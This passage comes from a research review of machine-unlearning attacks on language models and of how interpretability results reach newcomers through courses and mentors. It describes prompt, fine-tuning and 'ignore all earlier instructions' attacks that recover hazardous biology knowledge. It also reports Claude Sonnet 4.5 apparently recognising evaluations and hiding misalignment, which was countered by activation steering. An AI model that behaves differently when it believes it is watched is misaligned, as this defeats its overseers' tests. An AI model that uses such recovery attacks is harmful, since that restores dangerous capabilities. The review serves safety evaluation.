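Prompts alone have given less consistent results. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods on Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 models. They reworded the WMDP biology questions, for example as conversations or without the technical terms, and also added irrelevant text. One kind of irrelevant text raised the accuracy of a Zephyr model unlearned with the ELM method from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. No other method showed a comparable recovery.

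The format of the answers accounted for part of RMU's low score. Only 40% of its replies were one of the four letters, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues scored the rest as guesses with a 25% chance of being correct, so the overall score was about 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 25 = 31%.

Jang's team describes RMU as showing "robust knowledge removal", but Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the same knowledge from an RMU version of Zephyr-7B. Jang's team showed only that RMU resists a particular set of reworded prompts. Li and colleagues had made a similar claim for CUT, the unlearning method in an early version of the WMDP paper, because linear probes and adversarial attacks failed to recover the knowledge. A failed extraction test is itself a negative result that depends on how the test was run. GCG, an automatic search for adversarial prompts, had failed against RMU until Łucki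 and colleagues adapted it, mainly by changing what the search optimised. Their version raised the score to 53.9%, again without training the model.

The most recent of these studies, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026), fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on TOFU's invented authors and then tested four methods of unlearning two of them. Three methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 for how closely the resulting model resembled one trained only on the retain set, and RMU scored 0.765. A second model then wrote and refined eight kinds of prompts for each of 40 questions, and a third judged how much of the right answer each reply revealed. After unlearning, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the replies counted as leaks, compared with 87.5% before.

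Some of these leaks are clearly real, such as a reply that reproduced an entire sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his style, which no model could have guessed. But the paper's main example is a correct answer that an author named Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could have guessed from his name. Gupta and colleagues did not report how often a model trained only on the retain set would give answers that count as leaks, so the share due to guessing is unknown. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the automatic judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak.

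### Hidden or removed?

Deeb and Roger give a precise definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model would have learned that date, and its parameters would have been slightly different. After successful removal, there should be no such difference. In symbols:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer to the question, and θ and U(θ) are the model's parameters before and after unlearning. I is the mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about one quantity from another. If the mutual information is zero, no attack could recover any information about the answer from the parameters. The definition applies only to answers that can't be guessed from other knowledge.

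Nobody can calculate directly whether unlearning removed facts from a large model or only hid them, but a relearning test can help distinguish the two. Suppose unlearning reduces a model to guessing on 500 independent facts, and a team then trains it on 400 of them. If the other 100 facts are gone, the model should still get about 25 of them right by guessing. If they are only hidden, the training may bring back most of them.

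Deeb and Roger checked that their test could distinguish hidden facts from missing ones. They trained a model on some randomly generated names and birth years it had never seen, then tested it on others. It got at most 31.2% right, so the training had taught it little about the others. For a positive control, they made a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught the birth years to the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years fell to 35% after unlearning, then rose to 83% after the relearning test.

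Removal may have succeeded in one experiment, in which the model had learned the birth years in a separate round of fine-tuning. Gradient difference and training on incorrect answers each had a recovery rate below 35%, so the accuracy must also have been below 35%, close to the 31.2% of the model that had never seen the facts. RMU's recovery rate was still high. TOFU also consists of fine-tuned facts, and Deeb and Roger warn that tests on such facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse.

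An attack that restores a model's score can show that the knowledge was only hidden. If the score stays low, the knowledge may still be there for another attack to recover. Deeb and Roger say their test might miss a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model. An unlearning method can also hide some knowledge and remove the rest. With NPO, training on ten retain-set texts restored about two-thirds of what the model had lost, and the rest came back only with more training. A slow recovery could mean that the knowledge was well hidden or that some of it was gone.

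The evidence that unlearning hides knowledge rather than removing it is strongest for RMU on knowledge from a model's original training, because two teams recovered most of it using texts that should not have taught the answers. One successful attack on an RMU model is enough to refute a claim that the knowledge is gone from that model, but it doesn't refute the same claim about a model changed by another method.

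### The conditions these studies share

| Study | Models | Attacker's access | Form of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Parameters and activations | Multiple choice |
| Deeb and Roger | Mainly Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | Multiple choice |
| Hu and colleagues | Phi-1.5, Llama 2 7B, Zephyr-7B, Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | Mostly free text |
| Jang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama 3 | Prompts and output probabilities | Multiple choice |
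| Gupta and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Prompts | Free text |

All the models tested have openly available parameters, and none with a stated size has more than 8 billion parameters. Researchers have been slow to replace these models, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both still use Zephyr-7B for WMDP. Jang and colleagues found that results varied little between model families, but their models were too similar in size to show whether knowledge is easier or harder to recover from larger models.

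Researchers in all five studies also tried to remove knowledge from a model that had already learned it, so their results don't apply to a model whose developers left the dangerous texts out of its training data.

Li and colleagues intended unlearning for closed models, where a company applies it before letting customers use the model. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that RMU's developers assumed an attacker without access to the parameters. The best attacks found by Łucki and colleagues are therefore outside the protection that RMU was meant to give, but they are directly relevant to anyone who plans to publish a model's parameters. A company that sells fine-tuning is in between, because customers can train its model without seeing the parameters.

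The form of the questions can also change the result. Hu and colleagues found that their RMU model could again answer multiple-choice questions after relearning, but they could not get it to complete sentences on the topic. In Gupta and colleagues' study, RMU leaked most when the model had to complete a text (95%) and least when it had to choose from given answers (70%). The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different tests and material, but a claim about RMU based on either result needs to state the question format.

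Whether a method appears to work can depend on the metric. Gupta and colleagues also tested SPUL, which adds a trained prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. As the number of authors to forget rose from two to twenty, SPUL's score on the measure its developers had used fell only from 64.1% to 59.5%, but its resemblance to a model trained without those authors fell from 0.266 to about 0.001. Xu, Du and colleagues likewise conclude in their September 2026 survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that reported outcomes depend on how researchers define the target, what data they retain and which recovery tests they run.

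### What researchers have claimed

These are some of the conclusions that researchers have drawn, in their own words:

| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Maini and colleagues | "none of the baselines we consider show effective unlearning" |
| 2024 | Hu and colleagues | "current approximate unlearning methods simply suppress the model outputs" |
| September 2024 | Łucki and colleagues | "these methods cannot reliably remove knowledge from model weights" |
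| October 2024 | Deeb and Roger | "The tested unlearning methods remove a small ratio of information in our experiments" |
| 2025 | Jang and colleagues | "some machine unlearning methods may fail when subjected to straightforward prompt attacks" |
| August 2026 | Gupta and colleagues | "strong standard-metric performance alone is insufficient to establish robustness after unlearning" |

All six are versions of the weaker claim that current methods fail or that current tests don't establish success, rather than the claim that unlearning is impossible. Most also contain a limiting word, such as "current", "tested" or "some".

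Titles and headings tend to make broader claims than the text beneath them. Łucki and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Pawelczyk and colleagues, *Machine unlearning fails to remove data poisoning attacks*, whose title covers the whole field, though only for one use. They also cite a July 2024 post by Arditi and Chughtai, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, whose title is short but still names the method and leaves room for exceptions. One of their own headings reads "Existing unlearning methods are not different from safety training", although NPO did better than refusal training against every attack in their main comparison.

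The same paper also describes another team's result in two incompatible ways. Doshi and Stickland had tested RMU and another method using only prompts and similar techniques. Łucki and colleagues write in their review of related work that this team recovered "moderate amounts" of the unlearned knowledge. A few pages later, while arguing that such tests are inadequate, they write that the same techniques "failed to elicit" it.

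## Whether those tests show that unlearning is impossible

The attacks broke particular unlearning methods on particular models. To show that unlearning is impossible, researchers would have to rule out every method, as the perceptron theorems do for single-layer networks, and breaking more methods one at a time cannot do that. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), at Carnegie Mellon University and the UK AI Security Institute, also question whether the attacks show as much as people think about the methods they did break. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, they argue that some tests teach the model the answers and that the results change with the format of the questions.

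### Tests that may teach the answers

Feng had helped to create TOFU, the benchmark of 200 invented authors, and one of the experiments exposes a weakness in it. The team used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have been trained on anything about those authors. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the 2,000 questions. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. If the model had previously unlearned the authors, a tester would probably have taken the same rise as a sign that it was recovering the forgotten knowledge.

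Feng and colleagues blame accidental patterns throughout the benchmark, such as author names that can reveal a birthplace. The model may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions in general. Or some training and test questions may have been about the same author. The team writes that each question is about a different person, but there are ten questions per author. Whichever explanation is right, a model can improve on TOFU questions without recovering anything.

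A tester can check for this by giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger did this with invented birth years, so the objection is much weaker against their study than against relearning tests without this check.

Feng and colleagues also misreport a result from Łucki and colleagues. They write that five texts from the retain set almost fully restored an RMU model's score, but those texts came from the forget set. The mistake matters because a model is much more likely to learn the answers from forget-set texts, although ten retain-set texts worked almost as well.

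### How much a prompt can carry

Łucki and colleagues had also raised the RMU model's score to 53.9% by putting an optimised text of 100 tokens before each question. Feng and colleagues suggest that this text could have contained the answers. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the text can carry this much information:

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Choosing one of four options takes two bits. For about 1,300 questions and an accuracy of about 55%, they estimate that the text would need:

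1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The second figure is too high, because a model that guesses at random still gets 25%. If the text supplied the answers to 40% of the questions and the model guessed the rest, the model would score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%. That takes only 1,300 × 0.40 × 2 = 1,040 bits. A more efficient code, which makes every answer somewhat more likely to be right, could in theory achieve the same score with about 380 bits. So the text has more than enough room for the answers.

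Although the text had room for the answers, it more likely helped the model use knowledge that was still in its parameters. Łucki and colleagues optimised the text on fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to at most 18 bits. The search also compared the unlearned model's activations with the original model's, which could have added a little more information, but only about those questions. It had no access to the answers to the other 1,260 or so.

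Feng and colleagues tried to show that a prompt can inject knowledge. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used seven questions to optimise a text on that copy. Putting the text before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The text may have carried answers over from the copy, or it may have helped the original model use what it already knew. Feng and colleagues could test this by optimising another text in the same way on a copy that had not memorised the questions. If that text helped just as much, the gain would not be evidence of injected answers.

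The result does show a problem with the usual comparison. If an optimised text can improve a model that has never unlearned anything, testers should give the original model one too. Otherwise, some of what looks like recovered knowledge may be an improvement that any model would show.

### Scores that depend on the form of the answer

The 53.9% comes from checking which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability. When Feng and colleagues had the model write out its answer instead, the optimised text gave an accuracy of only 26.3%. They found a similar gap after relearning, especially with NPO. The models recovered their original accuracy when scored by letter, but not when scored by the probability of each option's full text.

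Which score matters depends on what the developer claims. If the claim is that the knowledge is gone from the parameters, a recovered multiple-choice score is evidence against it, as long as the test didn't supply the answers, because a model can't reliably pick the right option without some relevant knowledge. If the claim is only that the model won't explain a dangerous procedure to a user, the written answers are better evidence, and here they support the claim.

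The answer format can even change which method looks better. Feng and colleagues took 100 questions from each WMDP subject and searched for short additions that would make the model answer correctly. When the model had to choose a letter, both RMU and NPO made it slightly harder to get the right answer this way than with the original model. When the model had to write the answer, RMU made it harder, but NPO made it easier. Łucki and colleagues, who used multiple-choice scores, had found NPO more resistant than RMU.

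A test can make a good unlearning method look bad if it teaches the model the answers, or make a bad method look good if it uses the wrong format. Feng and colleagues found that models generally relearned from fewer examples when the examples were in the same format as the unlearning data, such as multiple-choice questions for both. A tester who used a different format might stop too early and conclude that the knowledge was gone.

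They recommend that testers report results in several formats and limit how much information an attack can add. They acknowledge that they examined only a few methods on academic benchmarks. Their results show that the tests can mislead, but not how often they have.

### Relearning from sentences of the same form

Training on harmless text can bring back forgotten answers, and researchers had mostly assumed that this happens because the text is about a related topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues reported in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026) that the form of the sentences matters more. They pointed out that an earlier benchmark had trained models more on closely related texts than on unrelated ones. With equal training, the related texts lost most of their advantage. On questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler text brought back answers about as well as text about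 the character.

For their main experiment, they made Llama 2 7B forget ten of TOFU's authors and tested whether it could still give the authors' full names. They then trained it further on one of two sets of questions:

- questions about the same authors that didn't ask for their names, such as where one of them was born;
- questions that asked for the full names of other authors.

In one comparison, 23 steps of training on the name questions brought back 80% of the forgotten names, while the same amount of training on the questions about the right authors brought back none. The team also ran both kinds of training on a model that had never seen the ten authors, and that model never produced any of their names. A relearning test needs this check, which shows that the recovered names were not learned from the questions.

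Unlearning seems to have mostly suppressed the standard wording of the answers. When Yoon and colleagues gave the model a sentence that began "The full name of the fictitious author born in" and stopped just before the name, the model filled in the right name about 90% of the time. Training on similar sentences restores the wording, and the names come back with it. The same could have happened with Deeb and Roger's historical dates if their questions were also worded similarly.

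As a simple remedy, the team had GPT-4o reword the questions in the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, so that the method could not succeed by suppressing one standard sentence. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the model produced no names in response to the name questions, even when given the start of the answer.

This is a real improvement, but the test was narrow. The relearning questions kept their original wording even though the forget set had been rewritten. An attacker could relearn with rewritten questions too, which would be a harder test. The unlearning also did a lot of damage. The average score on the retain set was 0.31 out of 1 with the rewritten questions, up from 0.16 without them but still low.

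### Methods that resist relearning for longer

Relearning works quickly if a small change to the parameters is enough to undo the unlearning. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, therefore looked for parameters that stay safe when someone changes them slightly. Their method, based on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), solves this problem:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of F(θ + δ) + λ·R(θ) ]

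Here θ stands for the model's parameters. F is low when the model has forgotten the forget set, and R is low when it still performs well on the retain set. δ is any change to the parameters no larger than ρ. Training searches for the change that would most undo the forgetting, and adjusts the parameters so that even this change undoes little of it.

Fan and colleagues combined SAM with NPO and tested the combination on Zephyr-7B, which answers about 64% of WMDP's biology questions correctly before unlearning. A lower score on those questions afterward means better forgetting.

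| Forget-set texts used for relearning | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 | 43% | 30% |
| 40 | 61% | 50% |
| 60 | 63% | 55% |

SAM prevented most of the recovery with 20 texts, but with 60, most of the knowledge came back. One would expect this, because SAM protects only against parameter changes up to a certain size, and more training can move the parameters further. SAM also lowered the MMLU score by two points, on top of the large drop from NPO.

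Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether changing a model's outputs could be enough to remove a capability. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained it on Korean again, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. But a randomly initialized model, trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. A similar experiment, in which models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

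So a model can behave just like one that never had the knowledge and still contain it. This is a serious problem for anyone who defines successful unlearning by behaviour alone. It also suggests a solution, which is to train a second model to imitate the first. This is called distillation, and it seems to pass on the first model's behaviour without the knowledge that doesn't show in that behaviour. AI companies already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models.

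Starting again from random parameters is expensive, so Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model only partly and then repaired it by distillation. They mixed its parameters θ with random noise N:

new parameters = (1 − α)θ + αβN

The model is unchanged at α = 0 and keeps none of its original parameters at α = 1, while β controls the size of the noise. On the language and arithmetic tasks, damaging the model more made relearning slower, but the damage took longer to repair. The strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the data did, and it used 60–80% as much computation. In the same experiments, SAM lost much of its effect after 500 steps of relearning.

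The result on WMDP was much weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, light damage (α = 0.25) slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average. The trade-off between forgetting and general ability was no better than with rival methods. Heavier damage was impractical because at α = 0.6, the value the team had used for its comparisons on the small tasks, the repaired model scored 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing.

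Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair training. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in Gemma's original training. In their smaller experiments, repairing the same amount of damage took 20–35% of the original data. They expect that a large company could afford that much training, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. We don't yet know whether distillation solves the problem for large models.

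*DUET* (2026) also uses distillation. It starts with a prompt that makes a model refuse questions about a topic, then trains the model to refuse without the prompt. In a test with 500 questions about Harry Potter, an instruction to ignore all earlier instructions raised the prompted model's score on the forgotten answers from 4.52 to 37.62, almost the level of the original model. The distilled model's score rose only from 5.98 to 7.27. Distillation made the model much more resistant to this attack, but the attack is weak because it changes only the prompt, and the bilingual model that imitated the English-only one had also behaved perfectly until someone trained it further.

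### Leaving the data out

Developers can avoid the problem by never teaching the model the dangerous material. This isn't unlearning in the usual sense, since there is nothing to undo, and evidence that it works is not evidence that any of the methods above work. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

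They searched the training data for documents with at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they removed every such document, about 8% of the total. In another, they used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

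The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps can consistently undo the existing safeguards that developers add after training. An attacker who uses 300 million tokens of relevant text is also teaching the model something new rather than recovering hidden knowledge, and no kind of forgetting could prevent that.

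The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. Another safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with documents in the prompt. The team also stopped training once its unfiltered model got about half of WMDP's biology questions right, so these models were weak for their size. More capable models might infer more of the missing knowledge.

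### Why the literal claim is false

A developer can always achieve exact unlearning by retraining a model without the data, so the claim "machine unlearning is impossible" is false when taken literally. Researchers dispute whether a method that needs less compute can achieve the same result and withstand attacks.

A developer could limit the expense of retraining by saving up requests and handling many at once, but would still have to pay for a whole training run for each batch. Lee's team reduced the cost by only 20–40% on its small tasks. At the same ratio, forgetting one topic would still cost $60–80 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. People who say unlearning is impossible may mean that no affordable method is reliable. That claim is much easier to defend, but whether it is true depends on the budget, the attacker and the methods available at the time.

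### Goals that successful removal would not meet

Even perfect removal would disappoint some of the people who want it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), by a large group of experts in machine learning, law and policy, distinguishes between removing data from a model and suppressing certain outputs. Lawmakers and researchers often expect one to achieve the other.

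Suppose a company removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from its training data and retrains an image model. The model may still be able to draw something that looks like Spiderman by combining other things it has learned. The company could remove the pictures because they are separate items in a dataset, but it can't remove the idea of Spiderman, or a general understanding of how to make a toxic molecule, in the same way.

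Suppression also has limits. A filter on a model's outputs may stop it from drawing Spiderman, but the influence of the training pictures stays in the parameters, so filtering may not satisfy someone who has a legal right to have their data deleted. Lawyers still disagree about whether the European right to erasure covers trained models. A filter also can't control what people do with an output that looks harmless.

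These arguments would hold even if someone invented an unlearning method that took little compute and that no attack could reverse. They don't imply that unlearning is useless, despite the paper's title. Bogen and colleagues doubt that it will ever ensure full legal compliance, but think it may have limited benefits.

The table gives a claim that the evidence supports for each aim. The experiments all used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

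| Aim | Who has access to the parameters | Best evidence | Defensible sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the influence of particular training data | Makes no difference | Retraining without the data does this by definition. | Exact unlearning is possible, but usually too expensive to repeat for each request. |
| Get the same result for less | Anyone who can fine-tune the model | Lee and colleagues | Imitating a retrained model's outputs can leave the knowledge in place. Distillation into a heavily damaged copy worked on small tasks, at 60–80% of the cost of retraining. |
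| Stop users from getting help with a topic | Only the company | Jang and colleagues; Łucki and colleagues; Feng and colleagues | Some prompts restore the multiple-choice scores of some unlearned models, but written answers may not recover. |
| Stop people from getting help with a topic when they can train the model | Customers who can fine-tune it, or everyone | Łucki and colleagues; Deeb and Roger; Fan and colleagues | Brief fine-tuning reverses most of the effect of RMU. SAM slows the recovery but doesn't prevent it. |
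| Publish a model that never learned a dangerous topic | Everyone | O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering the training data withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the model can still use information from its prompt. |
| Prevent any output that resembles the removed material | Makes no difference | Bogen and colleagues | Removing the data can't guarantee this, even if the removal is complete. |

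## What courses, reading lists, talks and hiring tell newcomers

People new to AI alignment are more likely to start with a free course, a reading list or a mentor's web page than with the studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and unlearning described above. Such introductions have room for only a line or two about an experiment that took thirty pages to report. The examples here date from 2025 and 2026 unless stated otherwise. Most concern mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does by studying its internal workings, so they show little of what newcomers hear about unlearning or debate.

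### Courses and reading lists

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour course that people take over six days or six weeks. BlueDot reports that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 across all its courses, which it calls "the main entry point into the AI safety field". That description is advertising, but the courses clearly reach many newcomers and can affect what they do next. For example, dtennant wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the unit on mechanistic interpretability "was the one that changed what I'm working on".

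BlueDot Impact gives no verdict of its own on SAEs in its *Unit 4* reading list. The four core readings on how AI thinks include an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* by Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025). In BlueDot's second list, on interpretability in practice, two of the five core readings are about probes, while *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, is optional. An introduction to the same line of research is a core reading in *Unit 6*, part of a separate BlueDot course. A course has to leave most things out, so making a paper optional isn't a verdict on it, but a newcomer who is short of time could easily think it is.

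ARENA, a coding curriculum for future alignment researchers, has a section on SAEs. According to *SAEs on real models*, from the unofficial companion arena-in-12-weeks, ARENA uses "feature" for a property of the data and "latent" for a direction that an SAE has learned, so that students don't assume the two match. Students therefore learn the technique along with the main open question about it, which is whether latents match features. Callum McDougall, who posted the call for applicants to ARENA 5.0, also co-wrote DeepMind's negative post about SAEs.

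In the *Week 6* overview for its own course, MAIA, a student group at MIT, summarises Nanda's view as "interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI". His post is called *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, and "never" makes the forecast sound more final than "will not". MAIA does keep his practical conclusion that interpretability should be one of several defences.

### One announcement in several versions

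In March 2025, after linear probes had beaten SAEs at detecting harmful requests, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". Two months later, Hendrycks and Hiscott mentioned this in the article that BlueDot assigns. On the AI Frontiers website, they wrote that the DeepMind researchers were "deprioritizing work on sparse autoencoders", but in the newsletter version they wrote that DeepMind was "deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability".

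The newsletter version is wrong, because DeepMind still has a mechanistic interpretability team, which moved from one technique to others. A newcomer who believed the newsletter would think a leading laboratory had given up on the whole field. The website version may be a correction, or the newsletter may have shortened it. Even the website version leaves out "fundamental" and "for the moment", so readers can't learn from it that the team was still willing to use SAEs.

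Smith and colleagues had left out the same qualifications in their title, which ends "Deprioritising SAE Research". Some readers will see only the title. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, part of an overview of AI safety research, lists the titles of five critiques of this kind of work. One is *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, which is mostly a defence of SAEs.

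### What mentors write

MATS is a research programme that matches newcomers with experienced researchers for 10 to 12 weeks. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that round was the programme's largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Applicants choose between mentors partly by reading the mentors' pages.

Lee Sharkey worked on SAEs before he turned to a rival method, parameter decomposition. On his MATS page, *Lee Sharkey*, he writes that sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, "has various issues", and cites a review he co-wrote for details, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). He also admits that his own method has gaps. He wants projects in his group to draw on the ideas behind parameter decomposition, but he won't tell fellows to work on a particular direction.

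Arthur Conmy, who now works at Anthropic, co-wrote the DeepMind post that reported the best-known negative result on SAEs. He wants MATS fellows to measure interpretability techniques against baselines. His MATS profile, *Arthur Conmy*, still mentions SAEs as a particular interest, so unless it is out of date, he has not given up on the method.

Nanda has written the most advice, and his view of SAEs has changed. In his 2024 talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, he said SAEs were his team's focus and he was particularly excited about them. In *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* (February 2025), he was less excited and thought them "unlikely to be a silver bullet", but was still happy to supervise work on them. He suggested projects to measure their faults, such as testing whether the labels people give to features are too general. According to the dates on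 Nanda's list of posts, that post came seven weeks before the DeepMind post, so applicants could read his less enthusiastic view before reading about that experiment.

In August 2025, Nanda told applicants in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that SAEs had their uses but were "easy to waste effort using" if something simpler would do at least as well. This is good advice about almost any technique, and it keeps the comparison with a simpler method.

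Nanda's fullest statement is in his career guide, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (September 2025). He warns that the field is at the "tail end of a fad of incremental sparse autoencoder research". He is criticising papers, including some of his own, that slightly improve the design of SAEs, apply them to something for the first time, or pick a task and see how SAEs do on it. He isn't discouraging meaningfully different ways of learning a dictionary of concepts, or the use of SAEs as one tool in a larger project, and he particularly recommends SAEs to people who don't know exactly what they are looking for. In a footnote, he adds that the area already has too many people.

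Nanda is harsher about the goal of completely reverse engineering a model into something people can understand, which he calls "basically doomed". He thinks a model has some understandable high-level structure and then a very long tail of minor rules and biases that nobody could list in full. He bases this on the research as a whole, not on any one experiment. Elsewhere in the guide, he does include the kind of condition that slogans leave out, telling newcomers to try many strengths when they steer a model because its behaviour varies a lot with the strength.

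| Document | What it contains about a method | Study behind it | Conditions kept or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, two reading lists for Unit 4 | No dismissal in its own words | None | Does not apply |
| AI Frontiers, assigned by BlueDot | DeepMind "deprioritizing work on sparse autoencoders" | Smith and colleagues | Names the method; drops the task, the model and "for the moment" |
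| arena-in-12-weeks, on ARENA | No dismissal | None | Keeps open whether SAE directions match real features |
| MAIA, Week 6 | Interpretability "will never reliably catch deceptive AI" | A post by Nanda | Keeps the purpose; changes "will not" to "will never" |
| MATS, Sharkey's page | Sparse dictionary learning "has various issues" | A review he co-wrote | States none |
| MATS, Conmy's page | No dismissal; SAEs are an interest | None | Asks for comparison with baselines |
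| Nanda's February 2025 list | SAEs "unlikely to be a silver bullet" | No single study | Names open problems; still offers supervision |
| Nanda's August 2025 application page | SAEs "easy to waste effort using" | None | Keeps the baseline |
| Nanda's career guide | "fad of incremental sparse autoencoder research" | No single study; he links to his earlier comments | Keeps the kind of project and the kind of task |

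None of the dismissive passages in the table gives the model size, the amount of tuning or the implementation, but several keep some detail about the task or the purpose. This fits the earlier guess that people forget conditions that could apply to any experiment before they forget those particular to a method. However, most of these passages are advice about what to work on, so we wouldn't expect them to include details such as the learning rate.

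### Two harsh remarks in one talk

In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda made two remarks that a listener could easily run together.

The harsher one concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic tested it and found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model detected that it was being tested. The researchers took the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test, subtracted its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user, and removed the difference from its activations during the evaluation. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, so the researchers could look for misalignment again. Nanda said that, compared with this very simple trick, the field's long effort to understand models almost completely had been "basically fucking useless".

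He was talking about how much reverse engineering had contributed to solving this problem, not about SAEs. He did not describe anyone who had tried to solve it that way and failed. He also wasn't dismissing interpretability, since editing a model's activations is an interpretability technique and he offered the case as an example of one having an impact.

His next example was his team's work on SAEs, which took up most of 2024. He felt he had learned little in the first half of the year, when they were trying to improve their activation reconstruction scores. The team then began testing SAEs on practical tasks. He said they were "actually pretty great" at suggesting hypotheses nobody had expected, but had "just lost to dumb things" when the team already knew which concept it wanted to detect or manipulate.

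| | Nanda's talk | The team's written report |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detecting or manipulating a known concept | Detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data |
| Winner | Steering vectors and linear probes | Linear probes |
| Model | Not mentioned | Gemma 2 9B |
| Possible flaws in the test | Not mentioned | SAEs had helped to clean the data for the probes |
| What the team did next | Changed how it chooses research | Put fundamental SAE research aside for the moment |

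The talk keeps the distinction between known and unknown concepts, which is probably the most useful condition to keep in a one-sentence summary. But "manipulate" goes beyond the team's main published experiments. Smith's post and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues were both about detection. The closest match for the remark about steering is AxBench, which is by another group.

Nanda's praise also omits the conditions under which it holds. He did not name an experiment in which SAEs were "pretty great", and simpler methods have matched some of SAEs' successes at discovery. In the 80,000 Hours interview on BlueDot's list, he similarly said that probes, a simple, boring technique, "actually work". That is a fair summary for detection, but in AxBench linear probes were worse than SAEs at steering.

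### "SAEs don't work" in conversation

Conversations leave no text to compare with the source, so the evidence about them is anecdotal. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga recalls how excited researchers were about SAEs in 2023 and 2024, and writes that people now "tell me SAEs don't work, implying I should work on something else". He is almost certainly Adrià Garriga-Alonso, whom Sharkey and colleagues list as a co-author from FAR AI, a research organisation, so he was not a newcomer and knew enough to disagree.

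Agarriga thinks the verdict is an overcorrection, although SAEs had not helped in his own research on small networks, which he could analyse by hand. He gives several reasons why others lost faith. SAEs explain only about 80% of the variance in a model's activations. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs with automatic labels seemed to do as well on models with random parameters as on trained ones, though he suspects this reflects the labels more than the SAEs. He thinks the turning point was the DeepMind post. Although he is defending SAEs, he writes that the team was "stopping work on" them, which is broader than what Smith and colleagues had written and makes the negative result sound worse than it was.

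He does not say who these people were or which experiments they had in mind. He inferred the advice from what they said, and they might have meant only that the topic was crowded. His account shows that the slogan circulates among researchers, but not how often newcomers hear it or how many change their plans because of it. MATS could measure this by asking applicants which methods people had advised them against, what reasons they heard, and what they chose instead.

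Written hiring advice is less direct. In his career guide, Nanda says that hiring managers are making a bet with little information, so they look for evidence that is hard to fake, above all good public research. He doesn't tell applicants to avoid any method. But Sharkey considers, among other things, whether an applicant's research directions fit a well-developed theory of how the work would make AI safer. An assessor who believes that SAEs don't work could mark down a well-executed SAE project on that criterion, and the applicant might never learn why.

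### Three statements that sound alike

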